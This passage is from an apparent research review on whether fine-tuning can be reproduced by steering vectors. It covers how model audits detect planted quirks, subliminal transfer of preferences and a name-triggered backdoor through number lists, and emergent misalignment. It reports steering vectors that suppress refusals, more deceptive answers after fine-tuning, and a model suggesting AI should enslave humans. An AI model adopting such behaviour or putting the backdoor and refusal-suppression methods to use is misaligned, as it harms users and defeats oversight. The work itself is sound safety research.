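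This makes the experiment harder to interpret, because a model that has learned less should have a weaker trace whether or not overfitting causes the trace. The Qwen and Gemma results are therefore better evidence than the dramatic Llama result, since their traces shrank a lot while their beliefs changed relatively little.

In the emergent misalignment organisms, adding ordinary chat data to the training weakened the trace, but an agent given the activation differences still did better than one that could only ask the model 50 questions. The models trained with chat data behaved almost as badly as those trained without it, and the frequency of misaligned behaviour depended much more on the subject of the bad advice.

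Later work suggests that mixing hides the trace of fine-tuning from ADL more than it removes it. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compared the two models' scores for possible next tokens instead of their internal activations, and counted which tokens fine-tuning had raised most often. Three of the original ADL researchers worked on the study. The new method found more relevant tokens than ADL at every mixing ratio up to two to one, and an agent that used it got better grades.

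A likely reason is that a small shift barely raises the loss on ordinary text, so training does very little to remove it. Suppose "cake" should have a probability of 1 in 100,000 at a typical position, and fine-tuning has raised it to 4 in 100,000. The average loss on ordinary text goes up by only about 0.00002, compared with a typical loss of 2 or 3 for a small model. But comparing the two models' scores shows that "cake" has become four times as likely.

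In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) disagree more directly. They trained 61 organisms with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, on two models of about a billion parameters. They adjusted the training so that organisms with the same quirk showed it about equally often, which removes most of the confounding from weaker learning. With this control, adding an equal amount of unrelated data did not reliably make a quirk harder to find. An auditor's accuracy fell substantially in two of eight comparisons, rose substantially in two and stayed about the same in four.

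But these eight comparisons used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. The evidence against the earlier result is weak on the measures closest to ADL. Mixing had a moderate tendency to lower the logit-lens scores, but many of those scores were too low to use, and too few steering results were usable to draw a conclusion. The two studies are compatible if mixing weakens the constant shift that ADL reads but leaves other clues that an oracle can use.

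### Narrow organisms as stand-ins for ordinary post-training

Safety researchers study model organisms to learn about models that pick up bad traits in ordinary training. Minder and colleagues conclude that narrow organisms may be poor stand-ins for such models, at least for testing tools for examining a model's internals. A tool that finds a planted trait may only be detecting that every training example had the same subject. Minder and colleagues recommend mixing in as much unrelated training data as possible without losing the trait.

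Their main evidence is that ordinary chat training leaves little that ADL can detect. They compared the pretrained and chat versions of three models and saw no clear difference from the controls, except at a single position in Qwen3 1.7B, where the judge marked seven Chinese phrases such as "under the condition" as relevant. They also examined three models that other researchers had adapted to images of food, biomedical subjects or the Earth from above. These datasets are specialised but varied. The traces were faint, but in some cases the agent could still use them to describe the training.

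The chat result is weaker than it looks because ADL's decoding step produces single tokens. Single tokens describe a subject like cakes much better than a manner like answering helpfully, which has few characteristic words. The researchers also lacked the real chat training data and used a public dataset instead. Chat training may add a constant shift that this method can't express as single tokens.

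Szablewski and colleagues came closer to the realistic case by mixing the relevant examples for one version of each quirk into preference training, a normal part of model development in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. An auditor with an activation oracle identified the quirk in these models about 11% of the time, compared with an average of about 41% across all the directly trained organisms. These are small models with harmless quirks, but the result supports the worry that narrow fine-tuning makes auditing look too easy.

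Narrow training can also make reading a fine-tune look harder than it is. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) measure how unnatural an organism's activations are by the share of relevant ADL tokens. They also check its knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. Across 19 organisms they re-examined from *The Model Organism Lottery*, the logit lens worked better on those that had kept more of their general knowledge, with a correlation of 0.76. Some organisms may be hard to read because the fine-tuning damaged them.

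Sufficiency tests have a similar problem. Fine-tuning on a single subject encourages a constant shift in activations, which an experimenter can extract and add to another model. If a vector reproduces a narrow fine-tune in the original model, that is therefore weak evidence that one vector could reproduce broader training.

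## Preferences learned from unrelated number sequences

One of the model organisms that Minder and colleagues examined had learned to prefer cats by training on lists of numbers. This is an example of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from model-written data unrelated to that trait. In *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025), a *teacher* model that prefers owls writes number sequences, and a *student* model trained on them comes to prefer owls too. The teacher and student usually start as copies of the same original model.

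Number lists can't teach a student model facts about cats, so any facts in its answers about them must come from the original model. A constant shift in activations seems to transfer best when the original model already has what the shift relies on, so this should be one of the easiest cases to reproduce with a single direction.

### One vector from a prompt and one from training

Blank and colleagues made each teacher by giving the original model a system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation). The one for cats begins "You love cats". The teacher then continued sequences of random numbers. The researchers discarded badly formatted lists and had another language model flag any that might allude to cats, for example through the number 9 (nine lives). They trained students on 10,000 of the remaining examples, without the cat prompt, using a rank-8 LoRA. The original models were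 the chat models Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4b-it.

The models answered 50 questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" Untrained Qwen named cats in 2.0% of its answers. Students named cats in 67.7% of their answers on average over six training runs, although the runs varied a lot. The effect was much weaker in Gemma. The effect isn't limited to animals, since students of a teacher with a pirate prompt talked like pirates.

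The experiment compares two vectors, both averaged over the same number prompts x:

v_teacher = mean of [h_original(cat prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

v_student = mean of [h_student(neutral prompt + x) − h_original(neutral prompt + x)]

The student's vector is the ordinary difference vector. The teacher's vector measures how the cat prompt changes the original model's activations, with no fine-tuning involved. If the two point the same way, training on the numbers has moved the student's activations in roughly the same direction as the prompt would have.

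The student and teacher vectors point in similar directions. Their similarity rose during training but stayed near 0.1 for students of a neutral teacher. Some similarity could arise just because all the vectors come from number prompts, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average over traits. Each student's vector still resembled its own teacher's, but its similarity to other teachers' vectors was mostly near 0.

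*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) reports a separate experiment. Across 30 students, the cosine similarity between the student's constant shift and the shift from the teacher's prompt was 0.63, and students moved 26% of the way along the teacher's direction. That similarity is far above chance, but it means that only about 40% of the squared length of a student's shift lies along the teacher's direction.

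### Adding the vector and taking it away

In the tests described earlier, adding v_student to the original model raised the preference, and resetting the student's component along that vector removed over half of what training had added. But in Qwen, adding the vector raised the preference for cats less than fine-tuning did, and some preference remained after the reset, so Blank and colleagues accept that a steering vector doesn't fully explain the effect. The rest could come from other directions, or from changes that vary with the input and so cancel out in the average.

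They repeated the tests with a teacher that had been fine-tuned, rather than prompted, to prefer cats. Its students named cats only 19.2% of the time, even after nine passes through the data. Adding v_student to the original model reproduced 58% of the preference, and removing it from the student eliminated over 80%. The tests were also positive when the teacher wrote code or paraphrased ordinary text instead of listing numbers.

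The sufficiency results are less impressive because the researchers steered the model so strongly. In the main Qwen test, they added the vector at 0.6 times its natural size to every layer, though they had measured it at only one. The residual stream carries each addition forward, so by the end of Qwen's 28 layers the additions total about 17 times the measured vector. In other versions, they added it at a single layer, at five or seven times its natural size. The tests therefore show that the direction can produce the preference in the original model, but not that it does so at the size fine-tuning gave it. The reset doesn't have this problem because it only undoes the change that training made.

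Blank and colleagues also intervened on the teacher. When they kept the cat prompt but ablated v_teacher while the teacher wrote its numbers, students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference. Students did acquire the preference when the numbers came from the original model steered with v_teacher, without the prompt. So this one direction accounts for most of the prompt's effect on the training data, at least for the preference.

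### How numbers can teach a vector

Adding a vector for loving cats makes a model talk about cats. It also slightly changes the probabilities the model gives to numbers, for reasons that probably have nothing to do with cats. Filtering the data removes the talk about cats but leaves the changes in the numbers. A student trained on the filtered data can lower its training loss by shifting its activations along the same vector, because that changes its number probabilities in the same way. The shift also affects the student's answers about animals.

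Blank and colleagues call this process steering vector distillation, and they tested it without any system prompts. They steered teachers with various vectors, including random ones, and trained students on the resulting numbers. Each student's activations moved towards its teacher's vector. But a student's behaviour changed recognisably only if the vector had a recognisable effect when added directly to the original model.

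In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found further evidence that the link between cats and numbers is arbitrary. They added random noise to a model's weights and used the same noisy copy as teacher and student. The preference students acquired was 1.9 times as strong as without noise in Gemma 2B, and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B. If the link depended on meaningful associations, the noise should have weakened it.

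Learning the vector takes a lot of data, and Chen, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data*, offer an explanation. Suppose the teacher is the original model plus a vector Δ, and the student learns a vector v, starting from zero. Near the start, the student's excess loss is roughly

½ (Δ − v)ᵀ F (Δ − v)

where F, the Fisher matrix, measures how strongly each direction affects the number probabilities. The first step of gradient descent therefore moves v along FΔ, which can point somewhere quite different from Δ.

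For example, let Δ = (0.1, 1), and let F multiply the first coordinate by 100 and the second by 1. Then FΔ = (10, 1), whose cosine similarity with Δ is only 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, the first step takes v to (0.1, 0.01). The first coordinate is now correct, but the second, which makes up most of Δ, has covered 1% of the distance and will cover 1% of the remainder at each further step.

Such slow directions are easily lost in noise when the student trains only on the numbers the teacher sampled. Chen and colleagues recovered Δ almost exactly from a few hundred examples when the student trained on the teacher's full probabilities. With sampled numbers, recovery stayed well below that even after tens of thousands of examples. This may partly explain why the students in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* moved only a quarter of the way.

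### Why some preferences do not transfer

If a student learns a vector, it should acquire only those preferences that the vector can produce. Blank and colleagues tested this on 16 animals. For each one, they steered the original Qwen model with v_teacher and separately trained a student on the teacher's numbers. The preference rates from steering and training had a correlation of 0.752. Neither method produced a preference for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. Peacocks were an exception, since steering worked well but students had not learned the preference after two passes through the data, though they had after ten.

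The pattern also held in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. Very strong steering made these models name the animal even when asked for their *least* favourite, so the researchers counted only steering strengths at which this happened less than 10% of the time.

Steering may merely measure how strong the teacher's preference is. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained 102 teachers to prefer dogs, all from Pythia-160M, a small pretrained model. How well a teacher's vector steered the original model was strongly correlated with how much its student learned. But after they accounted for the teacher's own preference, steering explained only another 0.3 percentage points of the variance in student learning.

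This comparison differs because it holds the animal fixed and varies the teacher. A chat model told that it loves raccoons will probably state that preference nearly every time. If so, the strength of the teacher's preference can't explain why a preference for cats transfers and one for raccoons doesn't. The results for the 16 animals are still decent evidence for the vector account, though the same adjustment would make them stronger.

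### Transfer between models

The side effects of a vector on number probabilities should differ from one model to another, so a student with a different original model shouldn't learn the preference. Blank and colleagues trained several models on the cat numbers that Qwen2.5-7B had written, with these results:

| Student | Names cats before training | Names cats after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.0% | 67.7% |
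| Qwen2.5-14B | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 8.2% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 17.7% | 18.2% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| OLMo-3-7B | 1.5% | 1.7% |

The preference did not transfer even to other sizes of Qwen, which come from separate pretraining runs. Researchers can sometimes translate a vector from one model family to another, but a student trained only on numbers has no such translation.

Anthropic's summary of the original experiments describes transfer between two different models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because both had been trained from the same checkpoint. Blank and colleagues compared two variants of OLMo-3-7B, one tuned to follow instructions and the other to reason at length. Steering either variant with its own vector for a trait helped it predict what the other had written under the same trait. Steering reduced the instruction-tuned variant's loss by 57.3% on ordinary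 text written by the reasoning variant, and by 61.3% on ordinary text of its own. The benefit was smaller on numbers. These results suggest that the two variants still share the relevant structure, but the researchers didn't train one on the other's numbers to see whether the preference would transfer.

Preferences do sometimes transfer between model families, but the effect is small. Tang and colleagues ran thousands of training runs on small pretrained models and counted the students that ended up with a stronger preference than every control student. Among students with the same original model as their teacher, 97% did, with a median gain of 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14% did, with a median gain of 2.5 points. That is far more often than expected by chance, so a shared origin is not strictly necessary. The strongest transfer between Pythia models tended to need long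 training that damaged their general language ability.

Preferences transfer between model families more easily through ordinary text than through number lists. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* (2025) describes using normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about New York City or Ronald Reagan to other model families. Such text can have a slant that any model would pick up, so these results don't contradict the account of number lists.

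### LoRA, full fine-tuning and the optimizer

Blank and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning on Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and the preference did not rise above the original model's level in any of them. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) got the same result for Qwen in a concurrent study, *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. They also found that the effect is weak at very low and very high LoRA ranks and strongest in between.

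This restriction comes mostly from the training settings. *Subliminal Learning Happens at Every Rank* (Feng, 2026) points out that these comparisons used one learning rate (the size of the training steps) for all ranks, although lower ranks need a higher one. When the rate was tuned separately for each rank, low ranks learned the preference from 10,000 examples. High ranks and full fine-tuning still failed on that amount of data but succeeded with more, and full fine-tuning approached the LoRA results at a million examples. Repeating the same 10,000 examples up to 40 times helped less than adding new ones.

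Feng also found that Blank and colleagues had used the same random seed for every request when generating the number lists they released. As a result, the first number in each response was about as varied as a choice among 100 equally likely numbers, compared with nearly 800 in Feng's fresh data. This lack of variety may have made full fine-tuning look worse than it is, though Feng's data was also far larger.

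Full fine-tuning probably still learns something like a vector, but less cleanly. When Blank and colleagues fully fine-tuned students on numbers from steered teachers, the similarity to the teacher's vector exceeded 0.3 for every trait, compared with over 0.5 for LoRA. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) found that at low and middle LoRA ranks, one or two directions in the weight update accounted for nearly all of the transfer, while full fine-tuning spread its update over many. But the top few directions of a full fine-tuning update, scaled up to the size of the whole update, transferred the trait just as strongly as the whole update did.

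Researchers also disagree about the role of the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate. Adam, the usual choice for language models, also divides each parameter's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the experiments of Blank and colleagues, Adam produced subliminal learning and SGD didn't, even when both reached a similar training loss. They attribute SGD's failure to a small fraction of LoRA parameters whose gradients are so large that they drown out the weak signal along v_teacher. When they froze the tenth of the parameters that Adam scales down the most and gave all the others the same scale, the preference appeared without Adam.

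Nief and colleagues, however, found that SGD worked about as well as Adam on the same Qwen model. Blank and colleagues tried to reproduce this and couldn't. Tang and colleagues' results support Nief and colleagues' finding, at least for Pythia-160M, where SGD with LoRA was at least as effective as Adam once its learning rate was several hundred times higher. In full fine-tuning on 10,000 examples, Adam failed at all eight learning rates they tried, while SGD succeeded, although the successful students lost a good deal of general language ability. Adam evidently makes the effect easier to obtain, but language models probably don't need an adaptive optimizer for it.

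### Rival accounts

In 2025, Zur and colleagues proposed that subliminal learning comes from *entangled tokens*. A model has far more tokens than activation dimensions, so raising the probability of "owl" may unavoidably raise that of an unrelated token such as "087". Training on "087" would then raise the probability of "owl" too. Schrodi and colleagues later found that subliminal learning still occurs when the data contains no entangled tokens. Blank and colleagues add that a student with a preference for cats never names cats as its least favourite animal, which it might do if training had only made the word more likely in every context.

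Schrodi and colleagues instead attribute the effect to *divergence tokens*, the few positions where teachers with different preferences would predict different numbers. Training without these positions eliminates the effect. This is compatible with the vector account, because the student learns the vector from the signal in these tokens. Feng suggests that divergence tokens also explain why new examples help more than repeated ones, since each new divergence token rules out more of the alternative preferences.

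Hadley and Gultepe challenge the vector account more directly. They found that only students of *steered* teachers learn something like a steering vector. Students of prompted teachers, the kind Blank and colleagues mainly studied, acquired the preference but showed no clear similarity to the cat vector at any layer. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of vector. Hadley and Gultepe derived theirs from requests like "Tell me about cats" and subtracted the average over 55 animals, and a prompt about loving cats may shift activations differently while the model is writing numbers. But training a steering vector directly on the prompted teachers' data also failed. The choice of vector can't explain that failure, so the vector account may not hold equally well for every model.

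Nief and colleagues found that the shift also depends on context. Their Qwen students were trained with the default system prompt, which tells the model that it is Qwen. Students that named cats 39% of the time with this prompt did so only 2.6% of the time without it. Switching the LoRA on only at the word "Qwen" in the prompt recovered most of the effect, and switching it off only there removed most of it. So the update looks more like a vector triggered by tokens the student saw throughout training than a constant one. The researchers then patched activations from such a student into the original model, which was running with a different system prompt. The preference appeared, and it didn't matter which of many positions in the text they patched. The original model can evidently use the shift, even though it lacks the mechanism that triggers it.

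### Skills and backdoors

Preferences are simple traits, and a single vector works less well for more complicated ones. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small neural network with random weights, a function that could not have appeared in pretraining data. They then trained a student on the teacher's probabilities for unrelated text, with all digits removed. The student's predictions explained 38% of the variance in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

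The researchers also trained a steering vector directly on the task, which should show roughly the best that one vector at one layer can do. On inputs like those in training, the vector explained 39%, matching the student. On inputs outside that range, it explained only 11%, while the student managed 29%. Counting letters gave a similar result. The original model was right 27.3% of the time, the best vector raised this to 48.8%, and the best student reached 59.8%. When the correct count was outside the training range, the vector never produced a right answer, while the student did 11.1% of the time.

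Training on number lists can transmit even a backdoor. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on the teacher's number lists did so on 23.5% of such prompts and never on prompts with men's names. As in the risk task, a constant vector could in principle produce this if the original model's attention can already pick out women's names.

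## Broad misalignment reproduced in models that were never fine-tuned for it

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on subjects that aren't in the examples. This is called emergent misalignment, and six of the organisms that Minder and colleagues examined show it. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they trained OpenAI's chat model GPT-4o to answer 6,000 coding tasks with insecure code. According to Nature Asia's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the fine-tuned model wrote insecure code over 80% of the time. It also gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans.

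Emergent misalignment depends on the content of the training examples. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) recounts that models trained on secure code did not show the effect, and neither did models trained on insecure code presented as teaching material. Other researchers have since produced it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless advice about extreme sports. Training a rank-one LoRA can be enough to produce it, so it is a good candidate for a behaviour that a fixed direction can reproduce.

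### Adding the vectors to the original models

Cao and colleagues ran the sufficiency test on six chat models. They fine-tuned each one on insecure code with LoRA and computed difference vectors on the coding requests without the insecure answers. They then added the vectors to the original models and tested them on two standard sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 prompts) and HEx-PHI (300 prompts). The table shows the percentage of prompts for which judge models rated the answer both harmful and coherent.

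| | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0 | 11.5 | 18.2 | 0.3 | 21.7 | 27.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3 | 13.4 | 19.8 | 0.0 | 26.3 | 39.7 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0 | 19.8 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 28.7 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 1.6 | 21.7 | 57.5 | 4.3 | 32.7 | 62.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9 | 1.9 | 11.2 | 2.7 | 6.7 | 15.3 |
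| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2 | 0.6 | 20.5 | 4.3 | 8.0 | 34.0 |

The vectors raised the rate in every model on both benchmarks. In Qwen3.5-27B, vectors from models trained on medical, financial and sports advice also raised it. A direction taken from narrow fine-tuning is therefore enough to make these chat models answer many harmful requests they would otherwise refuse.

It is less clear that the vectors reproduce what fine-tuning did, because the steered models scored higher than the fine-tuned ones in all twelve comparisons. For Qwen3.5-27B on StrongREJECT, the gap could be noise. It is only 3.5 percentage points, about one standard error for samples of this size, and a second test in the same paper, with apparently identical settings, gave 33.6% instead of 23.3%. The gap for Llama is far too large to be noise, and fine-tuning had not increased that model's harmful answers on StrongREJECT. Across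 the 313 prompts, the original Llama gave seven coherent harmful answers, the fine-tuned Llama gave two, and steering with the vector taken from the fine-tuned model produced 64.

This is probably partly because fine-tuned models often answer in code. When asked to write fake reviews for an iPhone repair shop, the fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B produced unrelated Python. Its answer scored 0.8 out of 100 for coherence, too low to count as a harmful answer. The steered model complied in ordinary prose. Even among the StrongREJECT answers that did count, the average score for unsolicited code was 40 out of 100 after fine-tuning and 11 after steering. The fine-tuned models' rates of harmful answers may therefore understate how much their refusals had weakened.

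The steering was also stronger than the shift that fine-tuning had made. In a separate test on Qwen3.5-27B, Cao and colleagues varied the strength. With the vectors at their natural size, the original model gave only one coherent harmful answer to the 313 prompts. As they increased the strength, the share of coherent harmful answers rose to 37.4%, then fell to zero at the highest strength, where only four answers were coherent. This drop happened because the model's language had broken down, but it would have looked like recovery in a safety test that counted only coherent harmful answers.

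The result at natural size is the most informative for this report's question. The fine-tuned model answered 19.8% of these prompts harmfully, but adding its average shift to the original model reproduced almost none of that. The researchers added the vectors in different places in this test and the main one, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, it suggests that the rest of the fine-tuned model's behaviour comes from changes the average leaves out, and that the strong vector is better described as another way to cause harmful answers than as a copy of the fine-tuning.

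### What the controls rule out

As a control, Cao and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-27B on secure code and repeated the procedure at the same strength multiplier. The resulting vectors produced no harmful answers on either benchmark, and 612 of the 613 answers were coherent, so incoherence does not explain the absence of harmful answers. The control also shows that not every vector from a coding fine-tune produces harmful answers.

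But the researchers did not rescale the two sets of vectors to the same length. If secure code shifts a chat model's activations less than insecure code does, perhaps because the model already writes secure code, then the control vectors were shorter and steered the model less strongly. The secure-code result therefore can't separate the effect of a vector's direction from the effect of its length.

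Cao and colleagues also found the directions along which the differences varied most from prompt to prompt, combined them into new vectors and gave these the same length as the average difference. A vector built from the single leading direction produced no coherent harmful answers on StrongREJECT, and the rate levelled off at about 13% for vectors that combined many directions. This is some evidence that length alone isn't enough to produce harmful answers, although the zero could also mean that the answers were incoherent. Cao and colleagues conclude that the harmful part of the shift lies in a low-dimensional subspace. The shift shared by all prompts also seems to contribute more to harmful answers than the directions in which prompts differ, since the average difference gave at least 23.3%.

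The most useful addition would be a comparison with random vectors of the same length, because Korznikov and colleagues found that random vectors can weaken refusals.

The secure-code model gave harmful answers to 9.9% of the StrongREJECT prompts and 15.0% of the HEx-PHI prompts, about half the rates of the insecure-code model. The secure-code vector did not reproduce any of this effect in the original model. So fine-tuning on harmless code weakened the model's refusals in some way that the average shift, even when amplified, did not capture.

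### Misalignment or weakened refusal

Every prompt in these benchmarks asks for something harmful, and the original Qwen3.5-27B refused all 313 StrongREJECT prompts. Any vector that suppresses refusal will therefore score highly, and researchers have found a single direction that controls refusal in chat models. Betley and colleagues used the term "emergent misalignment" for something different, since their models could still refuse direct harmful requests while giving malicious answers to harmless open questions.

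Training on secure code doesn't cause emergent misalignment in Betley and colleagues' sense, but the secure-code model still scored half as high as the insecure-code model. A good part of the insecure-code model's score may therefore come from the loss of refusals that even harmless fine-tuning can cause.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored refusals separately from eight kinds of bad behaviour. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training. Average refusal rates changed little, by between −6.3 and +3.8 percentage points depending on the model. Other behaviours changed much more. In Llama 3.3 70B, refusals fell by 4.1 points, while the rate of deceptive answers rose by 45% of the gap between its original level and 100%. Deception rose in all eight models, though negligibly in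 Qwen3.8-27B, where fine-tuning had almost no effect on anything.

If steering works mainly by removing refusals, it produces a different pattern of behaviour from fine-tuning. Similar overall scores can't settle whether the patterns differ. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the eight questions usually used to measure emergent misalignment. In the median pair, the shift in at least one behaviour differed by 0.28 on a scale where 1 is the largest possible increase, four times what resampling the test items would produce. Fine-tuning on insecure code also produced an average score of 0.00 on those eight questions across their eight models. Their training settings differ from those of Cao and colleagues, but the result gives reason to doubt that every model fine-tuned on insecure code is misaligned in the original sense.

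A loss of refusals can't explain emergent misalignment in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes fine-tuning a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse. The model's misalignment score was 7% at the start, and the misalignment was confined to a few narrow areas. After training on incorrect answers, the model became broadly misaligned to about the same degree as the safety-trained version. Such a model would also suit the steering experiment, because it would have few refusals for a vector to remove.

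A competing explanation is that fine-tuning weakens the effects of chat training, so behaviour from pretraining returns. In *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the pretrained and misaligned models both gave one particular harmful answer a much higher probability than the chat model did. A broader comparison supports this explanation only modestly. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) scored pretrained and misaligned versions of Qwen models on the same questions and found a correlation of about 0.3 between their average scores. If fine-tuning had simply restored the pretrained model, the two versions should have agreed much more closely on which questions got harmful answers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because pretrained models are also bad at following instructions.

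Work that used open questions gives better evidence of broad misalignment. Cao and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which Dunefsky and Cohan trained vectors to make a model write vulnerable code, and the same vectors also made it give harmful answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Dunefsky and Cohan trained the vectors by gradient descent on the steered model, so the result shows that a direction trained for a narrow task can have broad effects, but not whether fine-tuning uses it.

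One test of difference vectors gave a nearly negative result. In *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment*, Syed (2026) trained four chat models of 1 to 3 billion parameters on insecure code and counted how many of 115 answers contained unsolicited code.

| | Original | Original with vector added | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned with vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
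| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 4 | 14 | 70 | 32 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4 | 4 | 83 | 32 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 4 | 4 | 49 | 28 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 4 | 4 | 55 | 17 |

Subtracting the vector from the fine-tuned models removed much of the behavior, and in three of the four models random vectors of equal length had less than half the effect. Adding it to the original models had no effect in three and little in the fourth. This is consistent with the vector being important to the behavior in the fine-tuned models but not enough to produce it in the originals.

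Syed's result is weak evidence against Cao and colleagues' findings, because Syed never steered above the vector's natural size and intervened so late in the network that little computation remained to act on it. Unsolicited code is also more a side effect of the training data than a form of misalignment. Cao and colleagues' own vectors carried over much less of the coding habit than of the harmful compliance, which is consistent with Syed's result.

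### Whether different datasets give one direction

Fine-tuning on medical advice and on insecure code might lead to broad misalignment through the same direction, as Soligo and colleagues argued in *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They took a "misalignment direction" from the activations of one misaligned model and found that its cosine similarities with directions from models trained on other data were mostly above 0.8. Ablating one model's direction also suppressed misalignment in models trained on different data or with larger LoRAs.

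Their direction comes from contrasting activations within a single misaligned model, so it isn't a difference vector. Such a contrast can pick up anything that distinguishes bad answers from good ones, including subject and style.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, found that the agreement extends to the parts of the model that produce the direction. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B separately on medical, financial and sports advice. In each model, they identified the attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) that moved activations most towards that model's misalignment direction. Three heads were in the top five of all three models. They then replaced the output of each model's top five heads with what the original model's heads would have computed.

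| Misaligned answers | Medical | Financial | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Transplanting the heads' outputs from one misaligned model into another restored 59% to 119% of their effect on how strongly the model preferred a misaligned answer to an aligned one. These tests used only nine prompts, and all the training data was advice.

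The fine-tuned models in such comparisons also start from the same model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) notes that Soligo and colleagues' model organisms all came from one released model, so the convergence was among updates to the same weights. The paper's explanation is that fine-tuning draws on a persona subspace already present in the model. Whether or not that is correct, high similarity between fine-tunes of one model is not evidence that other models have a corresponding direction. Syed tried translating directions between model families. Many of the translated vectors reduced unsolicited code, but random or perpendicular vectors often worked about as well.

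### The case against a single direction

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, repeated the comparison with more varied data and found that the agreement depends on the format of the training examples. Their datasets covered medical advice, financial advice, insecure code and unpopular aesthetic preferences, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on these preferences can also cause emergent misalignment. They then rewrote some datasets in a different format without changing the content. For example, they turned a medical question into a request to complete a function and put the bad advice in the code.

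| Original model | Training data compared | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences as code | −0.12 |

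The first row reproduces Soligo and colleagues' finding almost exactly, so a difference in method is unlikely to explain the low values in other rows. Changing only the format of the medical advice lowered the similarity to 0.46. It also made the training less effective, reducing the rate of misaligned answers by 52.5% on average.

The datasets could still have something in common despite the low similarity. Suppose medical training produces a direction m and insecure code produces m + 5c, where c is a direction for writing code that is perpendicular to m and has the same length. The cosine similarity between m and m + 5c is 1/√26, or about 0.2, even though both contain m in full. A model trained on insecure code often puts code into its bad answers, so a direction found by contrasting its bad and good answers could easily contain a large component like c.

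The ablation results are harder to explain this way. Li and colleagues' Olmo model trained on medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Ablating its own direction lowered the rate to 1.30%, but ablating the insecure-code model's direction raised it to 15.28%. In the example above, ablating m + 5c would remove only 1/26 of m from the medical model, so it would barely reduce misalignment, but it would not triple it.

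The two directions being almost perpendicular doesn't explain the increase either. If u and v are the insecure-code and medical directions, each with length 1, ablating u changes an activation's component along v from h·v to

h·v − (h·u)(u·v)

With u·v = −0.04, ablating u adds 0.04(h·u) to the medical component. To double that component, the activation's component along u would have to be 25 times as large as the medical one. More likely, ablating u disrupted something else that was suppressing the misalignment. The comparison includes no random direction, so it is uncertain whether this effect is specific to the insecure-code direction. The comparison does show that an ablation that reduces misalignment in one model can increase it in another, even when both come from the same original model.

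Soligo and colleagues can still claim that models trained on several kinds of bad advice share one direction that matters causally, but their evidence no longer supports a single misalignment direction that every harmful dataset leads to. Domingues and colleagues' finding that different datasets produce different mixtures of bad behaviour also counts against such a universal direction.

Cao and colleagues got harmful answers from one original model with vectors from insecure code and from three kinds of advice. If those vectors are as dissimilar as the ones Li and colleagues measured in another model, several nearly unrelated directions can have similar broad effects. Similarly, in the out-of-context reasoning experiments, a model learned the same fact from dissimilar vectors.

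### Misalignment that fades with distance

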